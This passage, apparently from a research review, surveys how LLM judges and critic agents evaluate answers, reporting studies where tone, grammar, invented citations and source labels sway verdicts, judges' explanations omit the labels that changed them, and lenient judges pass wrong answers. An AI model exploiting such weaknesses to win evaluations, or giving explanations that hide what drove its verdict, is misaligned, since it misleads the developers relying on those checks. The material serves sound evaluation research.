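| True, with grammatical errors | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

Three major factual errors lowered an answer's rating from GPT-4 by 621 points, but grammatical errors lowered it by 711. By the rating formula, GPT-4 would prefer the answer with major errors to the ungrammatical true one about 63% of the time. Based on the experts' ratings, the ungrammatical answer would win about 78% of the time. The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged fewer pairs, but they clearly did not share GPT-4's priorities. The prompt cannot explain the grammar penalty, because it asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

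GPT-4 also rated a long answer with three minor errors above a short correct one. It may have missed some of those errors, which were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers. But Wu and Aji also found explanations in which GPT-4 identified factual errors in an answer with major errors and still preferred it to the short correct answer. In those cases, a critic that reported the same errors would have added no new information.

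Their remedy is to have the judge evaluate accuracy, helpfulness and language independently, and to keep a separate Elo rating for each. This significantly improved GPT-4's evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of the crowd workers. Separate ratings let a developer, rather than the judge, decide how much a factual error should matter. The developer has to make that decision to pick an overall winner.

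#### Criteria in the prompt

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested listing the criteria in the judge's prompt. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They asked the judge for a preference on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, as well as an overall preference.

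The judges were given five criteria but did not weigh them equally. Across the models under test, the correlation between each criterion's score and the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

The correlation for style is striking, but it doesn't show that style caused the judge's preference. A judge may prefer an answer overall for some other reason and then give it a high style score as well. The correlation could also arise because good models tend to be good at several things at once.

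Feuer and colleagues tested the cause more directly in a second experiment, where they changed the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. For the other versions, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers without changing the factual claims.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
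| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, penalized sarcasm far more than a factual error. But sarcasm is the larger change, because it runs through the whole answer, while the error affects a single fact that the judge may have overlooked. Most users would also object to an assistant that is deliberately irritating. The experiment supports the claim that the judge penalized the wrong fact very little. It doesn't show that the judge would choose a polite, false answer over a rude, correct one.

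When Feuer and colleagues varied the benchmark's design for a single judge, the prompt template and the choice of baseline model affected the results most. So a developer can change a judge's scores by rewording its instructions, but listing the criteria does not determine how much weight the judge gives each one.

The judges may have picked up some of these priorities from people. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with public votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two benchmarks that have known correct answers. The public votes correlated with those benchmarks at 0.68 and 0.65, so human voters also rewarded qualities that the benchmarks do not measure.

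According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges.

### Current judges, emotional tone and invented citations

The October 2026 experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, which showed that newer judges penalize padding, also tested tone and citations. The tone test used 150 pairs from the same set of mathematics and science questions as the padding test. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful) and was instructed to keep its length and conclusion. An angry solution to a problem about two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and reaches the correct answer of $160.

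For citations, the researchers used 150 answer pairs from a broader set of user requests. The better answer in each pair is the one the original dataset marks as preferred. GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation for each answer, and the researchers added them one at a time. The table gives the share of verdicts that favor the better answer, for LLM judges only.

| LLM judge | No added tone | Tone on better answer | Tone on worse answer | No added citation | Citation on better answer | Citation on worse answer |
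|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% | 59% | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% | 62% | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% | 59% | 27% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% | 74% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% | 67% | 30% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% | 67% | 31% | 88% |

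#### Emotional tone

Giving the better answer an emotional tone reduced the median accuracy of the five 2026 judges from 97% to 30%, while padding reduced it only to 85%. Giving the worse answer an emotional tone made almost no difference, because the judges already rejected nearly all of those answers.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, penalized emotional answers about as strongly as its successors did, so this bias is not new. Feuer and colleagues' result for sarcasm fits the same pattern.

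It's less certain that tone alone caused the fall. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer, and an angry or fearful rewrite can make it less clear. Differences between pairs accounted for 90% of the variation in changed verdicts among the LLM judges, so some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that measuring how much of the effect comes from tone would require rewrites that keep clarity the same.

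Xu and colleagues tested milder rewrites, which human raters had checked, and found far smaller effects. On a scale from 1 to 10, a negative tone lowered the scores from Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.07 points on average, while a few scholarly terms raised them by about 0.17. The comparison is loose because this judge is different and older, and it scored one answer at a time. Still, the results suggest that a slight change of tone can have little effect on a judge's scores and that large effects need a strong change.

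As in the padding test, both answers in each pair are correct, so no judge accepted a wrong result. In fact-checking, a judge might also prefer a calm false answer to an angry true one, but these pairs do not test that.

#### Invented citations

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as the older account of authority bias predicts. It favored whichever answer carried the invented citation, so its accuracy rose when the better answer had one and fell when the worse answer did. GPT-4o and all five 2026 judges favored the answer without the citation. The 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 67% to 31% when the better answer had the citation and rose to 89% when the worse answer had it. The rise came from their tendency to reject the answer with the citation, not from better judgment of the rest of the answer.

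Calling this a bias is questionable. One of the added quotations has Nelson Mandela discussing the last stage of a bird's development in a 1994 interview, and it opens by repeating the answer word for word. A judge that looks for hallucinated claims should count such a quotation as hallucinated. The older judges' trust in fake references was more dangerous, since it let one false claim support another.

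But the judges may have marked down these citations without detecting that they were fake. They may mark down any citation at the end of a simple answer, even a real one. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations can settle this. Until someone runs it, a developer whose system has to cite its sources can't assume that a current judge will score those citations fairly.

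Where the citation appears may matter too. Xu and colleagues had an LLM insert plausible academic citations into the body of an answer, and Llama-3.1-8B's average score hardly changed. The score rose by 0.21 points on biomedical questions and fell by 0.16 on a benchmark of social reasoning, perhaps because readers expect references in biomedical writing.

#### Typed decision models

The typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, reacted in the same directions. Adding a tone to the better answer lowered the eight models' median accuracy from 99% to 42%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered it from 66% to 41%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%.

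The LLM judges' probabilities show that most of the cues in the experiment mainly changed low-confidence verdicts. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer also reversed high-confidence ones, so a developer who sends only the uncertain cases to a second judge would miss many of these errors.

### Why style affects the verdict

#### One quality colors the others

People who like one thing about a person often rate that person's other qualities too highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. An LLM judge could similarly mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. The judge writes its assessment word by word, so praise for an answer's style can influence the correctness score that follows.

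This explanation fits the near-perfect correlation between style and overall score in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, and the improvement Wu and Aji found when GPT-4 rated accuracy independently of helpfulness and language. But both results also fit a judge that recognizes the errors and gives them too little weight, as GPT-4 did in some of the explanations Wu and Aji read. Scoring each criterion independently would help with either problem.

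A direct test would change only an answer's style and check whether its correctness score changes. If that score changes, style has affected how the judge assesses facts. If only the overall score changes, the judge has assessed the facts properly, and the problem is how it combines the criteria.

#### A preference for familiar text

LLM judges also tend to favor answers they wrote themselves. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) cites earlier research linking this to a model's ability to recognize its own style and content. If judges prefer familiar wording in general, they would favor standard chatbot prose over writing with a language learner's grammar mistakes or an angry tone.

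The results on tone and grammar fit this idea but do little to confirm it, since none of these experiments measured how familiar a text was to the judge. Ordinary readers would dislike much of the same writing for other reasons. A preference for its own text also can't fully explain GPT-4's ratings in Wu and Aji's study, because GPT-4 wrote all the answers, good and bad, and Claude-1 also ranked the answers with major errors above the ungrammatical ones.

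#### Shortcuts that the explanation leaves out

A judge's written explanation might reveal when something irrelevant has swayed its verdict. To test this, Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a label describing the origin of each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels and counted how often the verdict changed with them.

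GPT-4o chose the first answer to the everyday questions 72% of the time when that answer was labeled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Replacing an "unknown source" label with an "expert" label raised the share from 44% to 62%. Gemini's shifts were smaller than GPT-4o's on four of the eight comparisons that both judges made, and larger on the other four. For both judges, several shifts were only a few verdicts in 100, which chance could produce.

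None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges instead justified their verdicts with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

A label about the date or the author is somewhat relevant, because an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. A judge that openly cited this reason would be defensible. But the judge's explanations here don't reveal that the label had any effect, so a developer would need to swap the labels to find out.

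Labels differ from style, however, and a judge may be more likely to mention an answer's tone than its supposed author. The judges also had to keep their reasons brief, which left little room for secondary factors. Some explanations do mention such cues. When Lukassen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, its published explanation mentioned the claim and dismissed it. Claimed majorities and the names of famous models did not clearly bias any of their five LLM judges from 2026, although they did bias several of the typed decision models.

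#### Directions in the model's activations

Xu and colleagues examined the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text, instead of reading the judge's explanations. They recorded activations for plain answers and for the same answers with a cue added, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. They then calculated the difference between the two sets of activations for the cases in which the cue changed the score substantially.

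For each type of cue, these differences lay mostly along three to five directions. To test whether a direction affects the score, the researchers changed the activations h of one layer while the judge was working:

h′ = h + α·v

Here v is the direction associated with the bias, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the direction made the judge score a plain answer as if it contained the cue. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

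Using the direction of one bias on another worked less than half as well as using that bias's own direction, but about three to four times as well as using a random one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

In these interventions, the researchers changed the activations and the scores changed with them, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The results show that moving the activations this way is enough to produce a biased score, though Xu and colleagues do not claim that bias always arises this way. The interventions covered only three types of negative cue, in open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and much of the evidence concerns notes about an answer, not its prose.

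Answers with a negative tone produced clearly different activations in Llama-3.1-8B, but their scores barely changed. A style that changes a judge's activations may therefore have little effect on its scores.

The directions also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks held out of training, a simple detector ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that read only the text. The detector needs access to the judge's activations, so an outside developer can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

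### The Polish appeal-board examination

Legal writing is a hard test for an LLM judge, because a ruling can have the right structure and vocabulary and still rest on a law that does not exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model took a multiple-choice test and wrote a ruling on a case that the researchers had not seen in advance, and the official examining committee graded the results.

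Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade written rulings, using eight criteria from the committee's documents. Of the 100 points, 30 were for the legal provisions, 30 for the analysis of the facts, and 30 for the structure of the ruling and the wording of its formal decision. The last 10 were for legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style.

No model passed the written part, and GPT-4o's grades often diverged from the committee's. Karp and colleagues list a tendency to cite irrelevant or even non-existent provisions among the main weaknesses of the models' legal writing. They had tried to prevent this by restricting the models to provisions and facts extracted from the case.

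Style could account for part of the disagreement. A ruling that cites only invented provisions but is otherwise flawless would lose at most 30 points under these criteria, and a grader that didn't detect that they were invented might deduct nothing. GPT-4o also received all eight criteria in one request, so the quality of the legal language could have influenced its separate score for the legal provisions.

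The more basic problem may be that GPT-4o had no way to look up the law. The workflow gave it the criteria, instructions and the ruling, with no mention of the statutes. Poland's Public Procurement Law has 623 articles, so anyone with the text can see that a reference to Article 700 is wrong. A grader without the text has to remember the number of articles, and may accept the reference however well or badly the ruling is written.

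The examination therefore shows that a detailed grading scheme did not make GPT-4o a substitute for the committee, but it does not show how much of the gap came from style. To find out, researchers could write rulings with real and invented provisions, each in polished and plain language, and have GPT-4o grade all four versions with and without the statute. If polished language makes invented provisions harder to detect, GPT-4o would miss more of them in the polished rulings.

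## Why a judge passes false claims when length and style are not to blame

The usual explanation for a missed hallucination is that the answer's polish distracted the judge. For example, *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports 105,600 evaluations with three leading judges and concludes that judges often write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on surface features.

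Besides being distracted by length or style, a judge may pass a false claim because it lacks the material that contradicts it, or because it accepts almost everything. If distraction were the main cause, judges would pass far fewer false claims in plain answers.

### Wrong answers with little to distract the judge

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges assess the same answers twice, once alone and once with the reasoning the answering model wrote first. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that correctly answered only 23% of the factual questions in one test set. In the paper's examples, the whole answer is a name or a year, so a judge has almost no style to react to.

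The paper reports errors as shares of all answers. Converted to shares of the wrong and the correct answers, its results for four of the ten judges are:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, answer alone | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer alone | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
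| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Fluent but false reasoning clearly distracts the weakest judge, Qwen3-8B, raising its misses from 50% to 86%. One such piece of reasoning gives the wrong name for a woman in a music video and then builds a plausible story around her. When Tu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, so the smoothness of the text mattered too.

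The stronger judges passed fewer wrong answers when they had the reasoning, partly because they found mistakes in it. They also rejected more correct answers, and d′ did not rise for either DeepSeek-V3.1 or Claude, so they had become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Good writing still influenced them, however, and every judge became more likely to pass wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning.

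Distraction is a weaker explanation for the results where judges saw only the answer. With no reasoning to sway it, the best of these judges still passed 29% of the wrong answers, so something else must cause most of those misses.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Cause | What to change | Expected result |
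|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Make the answer plainer or shorter | The judge catches more false claims |
| Missing source | Give the judge the source | The judge separates false claims from sound ones better |
| Leniency | Tell the judge to be stricter | The judge catches more false claims and rejects more sound ones |

The false-alarm rate distinguishes the last two. Giving the judge a source should help it tell true claims from false ones, while making it stricter should mainly lead it to reject more of both. Leniency can also be detected without either change, because a lenient judge that already has the source and a short, plain answer still passes wrong answers far more often than it rejects right ones.

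The causes can act together. A judge may also have everything it needs and still be unable to work out whether a claim is true, in which case it will remain poor at telling true claims from false ones whatever the researcher changes.

### The missing source

Someone asked an AI system what people typically pay to put a second floor on their house. Its search returned three passages, and it replied that they were not enough to work out the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar and colleagues showed the reply to a judge three times without the passages, and it found nothing wrong. The same judge flagged the reply when it was given the passages.

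Style does not explain this miss, because rewriting the reply in plainer words would not have exposed the error. The reply is cautious and doesn't guess, which is how a good reply reads when the information really is missing.

#### The same judge with and without the source

The example comes from a large experiment on seven public datasets that kept the judge, its instructions and the scoring the same and changed only whether the source was provided. For some tasks, the instruction or the problem itself counts as the source. The LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth results below cover three judges, and the other rows are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

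| Dataset | What the judge checks | Source | Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 1,100 claims from 11 smaller datasets | Document | Balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved passages | Passages | F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| FRANK | Sentences in news summaries | Article | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
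| HaluEval | Answers to questions | Supporting facts | Balanced accuracy | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| HaluEval | Dialogue | Supporting facts | Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| HaluEval | Summaries | Document | Balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |
| IFEval | Responses to detailed instructions | Instruction | Share of violations caught | 38% | 78% |
| WMT-MQM | Translations in three language pairs | Original sentence | Share of errors caught | | 7 and 11 points lower in two pairs |
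| GSM8K | Arithmetic solutions | Problem | Only in the revision experiment | | |

A better judge did not make up for a missing source. The F1 score combines recall and precision, and is computed here from the characters that the judge and the human annotators marked. On RAGTruth, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source passages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose list price is 10 to 17 times lower, scored 0.336 with them. On LLM-AggreFact, the best judge without the source document scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the source.

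The gain follows the pattern we would expect if the judge's errors came from a missing source. On LLM-AggreFact, false alarms fell from 43% to 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, inferred from its balanced accuracy, rose from about 58% to 74%. A change of threshold could not have improved both rates.

Without the source, though, a judge does not always let errors through. On FRANK, it flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the false sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. The instructions probably contributed to the over-flagging, because they listed the kinds of errors to look for. A judge that is told to look for errors but can't check anything may flag nearly everything, and one with milder instructions may pass nearly everything, but neither can separate false claims from sound ones.

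The judge also has to be able to use the source. On HaluEval's dialogues and summaries, the gains from the source were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the judge could not use long documents. For translations out of English, seeing the original sentence made the judge perform worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning had carried over into a language it reads less well.

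#### How far to trust the numbers

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak work for a company, Hosho, and several of their results depend on software that matches a judge's complaints to errors marked by humans. When a small language model did the matching on a larger RAGTruth sample of 562 errors, the judge was credited with finding 65% of them without the passages and 91% with them. A stricter rule, which only checks whether the quoted text overlaps, gave 95% and 92%, so the gain vanished. However, that rule also credits a judge that quotes most of an answer without identifying any specific error. A second language model's matches largely agreed with the first's on RAGTruth, but no person checked them.

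The LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth results in the table avoid the problem. They use the labels and the scoring method that came with the datasets.

The researchers also wrote down their predictions before the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the target and 50 at least went in the expected direction. Most of the numerical predictions derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems behind the paper, failed, but the basic contrast between judges with and without the source held up much better than the theory. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot yet confirm when they were made.

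#### Which material helps

The judge is more accurate when it has the correct passages, not just more text. With passages from another answer, its recall on RAGTruth rose from 61% to 76%, but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. It flagged more text and caught some errors by chance. With the correct passages, its recall was 92%, with 7.5 false alarms per sound answer.

The judge did not need much of the correct source, either. Given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 5 points.

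Giving the judge a reference answer is risky. On FRANK, adding a correct human summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began to reject true sentences that the summary left out. But on HaluEval's questions, which have a single correct answer, the judge did better with the reference alone (0.919) than with the supporting facts (0.852).

Incomplete material can make a judge miss errors that it would otherwise catch. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer documents regularly replace. They wrote answers that cited a replaced document as the current one, and gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of that document and its replacement. In some runs they also gave the judge a record of replacements, after deleting half its entries.

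For the 24 deleted entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors when given only the texts, but only 1 when the record described the old document as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, but also caused false alarms on documents that were still valid.

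These judges had evidence of the replacement and still followed the record. Shah and colleagues tested one kind of error on one collection and do not claim to know why the judges behaved this way. For developers, the result means an incomplete database may be worse than none if the judge's instructions present it as authoritative.

#### A checker that writes no text

If comparing claims with the source is most of what it takes to catch false ones, a much simpler program should be able to catch them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with their fact-checking program, which is built around an entailment model. The program links each claim in the answer to sentences in the source and looks for patterns such as unsupported claims or claims that conflict with the evidence.

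On 390 RAGTruth answers, this checker found 92.7% of the marked errors, and the LLM judge given the same passages found 91.5%. The checker raised 5.6 false alarms per sound answer, compared with 7.5 for the judge. These figures rely on the automatic matching. The links between claims and evidence were essential, since the entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it just compared pairs of statements.

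The checker failed on summaries. On 200 pairs from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A good summary rephrases its source, and the entailment model classified rephrased claims as unsupported. A program without a language model can therefore match an LLM judge when the answer stays close to the source's wording, but access to the source doesn't help if the program can't recognize paraphrases.

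#### When a model acts on the feedback

Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise. A false alarm can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues measured this on three datasets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and smaller open models revising their own answers. They scored the answers automatically against fixed answers or constraints, without an LLM judge.

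| | IFEval: constraints satisfied | HaluEval: questions correct | GSM8K: problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from the judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from the judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

IFEval tests whether responses satisfy constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. When the models revised using feedback from the judge without the source, they fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When they were only asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The feedback therefore didn't help them fix more constraints, and it led them to break about six times as many. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as violated, and the models broke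 the other 146 while making other changes. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

The fall from 84% to 70% came from a setup few developers would build, in which the judge saw the response but none of the instruction. A later test hid only the constraints, as happens when they are in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive, and the share still fell by 8 points.

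The other datasets give weaker support. On HaluEval, feedback from the judge without the source did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, so the harm may come from revision itself. On arithmetic, the bare request did by far the most damage, and Gemini's complaints were mostly wrong even when it was given the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, its feedback improved the results on all three datasets when it had the source and worsened them when it did not.

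### Leniency

Leniency is a judge's tendency to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. To isolate it, a researcher needs a judge with enough information to check the answers, and answers with little in them that could bias it. The 2024 trivia study by Thakur and colleagues comes close, because the answers were short and every judge had the correct answer to compare them with.

They described each judge with two numbers. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and in the remaining cases says "correct" with probability P₊. A judge with no preference would have a P₊ of 0.5. The share of wrong answers that it passes is then

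miss rate = (1 − P_c) × P₊

GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, so it would pass about 9% of wrong answers. Llama-2-70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P₊ of 0.99, so it would pass about a third of wrong answers and reject almost no correct ones. Most judges were also lenient, but LLM judges don't have to be, since JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, had a P₊ of only 0.19.

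GPT-4 Turbo's misses were also concentrated in answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. It caught only 34% of these, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. Lenient judges may mostly err by accepting answers that are close to correct.

#### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, found much stronger leniency on a harder task. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged all the feedback, including its own. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.5% of it was wrong. The wrong feedback included incorrect fixes and descriptions of code that did not exist in the student's program.

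Each judge here had the source material: the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. Its instructions were to find the mistakes in the program, compare them with the correction, and then assess each piece of feedback. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this "rubber-stamping".

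A judge with those two rates has a d′ of about 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's d′ is also about 1.1, so it was no better than the others at telling wrong feedback from right. It was less lenient, so it caught more of the wrong feedback (53.5%) but also accepted less of the correct feedback (83.8%).

Leniency therefore explains only part of the misses. These judges also often could not tell whether a comment about a program was right. If a judge with a d′ of 1.1 had a threshold that made its two error rates equal, it would flag about 70% of the wrong feedback and about 30% of the correct feedback. Because so little of the feedback in the data was wrong, about five of every six flags would be mistakes.

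The prompt may have encouraged some of the leniency. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, and its worked example began with a piece of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues did not test a version without these features. They also studied only one task, with models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may differ for other judges.

#### The minority veto

A majority vote doesn't correct for leniency when most of the judges are lenient. The majority of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the wrong feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback as soon as a set number of judges call it invalid. A threshold of four judges worked best, catching 30.9% of the wrong feedback while still accepting 95.5% of the correct feedback.

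The paper mostly evaluates the veto by how well it estimates each model's overall share of correct feedback. After the researchers repaired many replies in the wrong format, the largest error was 17.6 percentage points for a single judge, 4.8 for the majority and 2.8 for the veto. Without the repairs, the majority's error was 14.8 points, while the veto's changed little. The researchers used human labels to choose the number four, so a developer would also need some labeled examples.

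The veto missed more than two thirds of the wrong feedback, yet the estimate was off by only 2.8 points. This can happen because the wrong feedback that the veto accepts and the correct feedback that it rejects partly cancel out.

Lowering the number of votes needed to reject feedback even further would not solve this. About 26% of the wrong feedback got past all 14 judges (a figure caption in the paper says 29%), so even a single-vote veto could catch only about three quarters of it. That veto could also reject up to 42% of the correct feedback, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of it.

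#### The regression correction

The second remedy corrects the overall score and leaves the individual verdicts unchanged, as Lee and colleagues do. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of wrong feedback. A model whose feedback is 93% correct then appears to be 94.5% correct, while one whose feedback is 70% correct appears to be 89.7% correct. Leniency therefore inflates the scores of weak models most and hides much of the difference between models.

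Lee and colleagues start from known error rates, whereas Jain and colleagues estimated the judges' error rates together with the true shares of correct feedback. They chose the 28 error rates and 14 shares that best fit 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a model. They also required the fit to stay close to the known values for any model whose feedback humans had labeled.

Without labels, the method was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, it matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its largest error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's feedback, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes. A student also can't use it to find out which comment is wrong, so it is useful for comparing models but not for catching hallucinated claims.

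#### Stricter instructions

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two reviewer models on scientific manuscripts with 145 verified errors. Telling the models to verify the content raised the share of errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%, so they still missed nearly four in five. The increase fits the idea that the models were lenient only because their threshold for flagging errors was too high, but if that were the whole explanation, stricter instructions should also produce more false alarms.

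*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on written reasoning with known errors. Prompting the judges to look for omissions helped them catch 11 percentage points more of them, but raised their false alarm rate on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%. It also made them worse at finding contradictions and hallucinations. Telling a judge to look for one kind of error can therefore make it more likely to miss other kinds.

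### What each cause means for a critic

If an answer's style distracts the judge, a critic can help by giving the judge specific objections to weigh against a pleasant overall impression. This works only if the judge gives those objections enough weight. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 did not always give enough weight to the errors it noticed.

If the judge is lenient, a critic's one-sided instructions help counteract that. But a stricter prompt or a minority veto does the same, so a developer should compare the critic with those simpler remedies at the same false-alarm rate. The programming study suggests that a critic that is better at the task, such as one that can run the student's code, would help more.

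A critic without the source cannot make up for it by being more suspicious. It can still catch errors that contradict common knowledge or the answer itself, but many hallucinated claims do neither. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge without the source an extra check for contradictions within the answer, its recall fell from 65% to 30%, because the errors contradicted the source passages and not each other. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes more generally that an evaluator missing evidence has to look for it before deciding.

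A suspicious critic could read the reply about the second floor and object that the system gave up too easily. But the system would have written the same reply if the passages had said nothing about cost, and then the objection would be wrong. The critic can tell the two cases apart only by checking the passages, so it needs to have them or be able to find them.

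## How a critic agent works

A critic divides an answer into individual claims, picks the ones worth checking, looks for evidence, and passes its objections to the model or person that gives the verdict. Published systems carry out these steps differently, and several skip some of them.

Suppose a user asks a model whether rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat. The model writes a fluent 300-word answer. It explains that uncooked rice can contain *Bacillus cereus* spores, that the spores can survive cooking, and that the bacteria can produce a toxin in rice kept at room temperature. It adds that reheating may not destroy the toxin and advises the user to throw the rice away. All of that is correct. Near the end, the model also claims that rinsing cooked rice in cold water "cuts bacterial growth by 83% (Harlow and Pettersen, 2016, *Journal of Domestic Food Safety*)", but neither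 the study nor the journal exists.

The primary judge gives the answer 9 out of 10 and praises it as clear, accurate and well supported.

### From the answer to a list of objections

#### Splitting the answer into claims

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with a fact-checking tool. The tool first separates an answer into atomic facts, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. It then rewrites each fact so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer. For example, "They can survive cooking" becomes "*Bacillus cereus* spores can survive cooking".

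The sentence about rinsing contains at least three claims: that the study exists, that it reported an 83% reduction, and that rinsing has this effect. Separating them matters because a reference can be wrong in several ways. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, distinguishes between sources that don't exist, real sources that an agent misapplies, and citations to the wrong paragraph. A critic that only checks whether a source exists would miss the last two errors.

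Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If "leftover rice is safe to reheat if you chilled it promptly" becomes "leftover rice is safe to reheat", the critic will object to a claim the answer didn't make.

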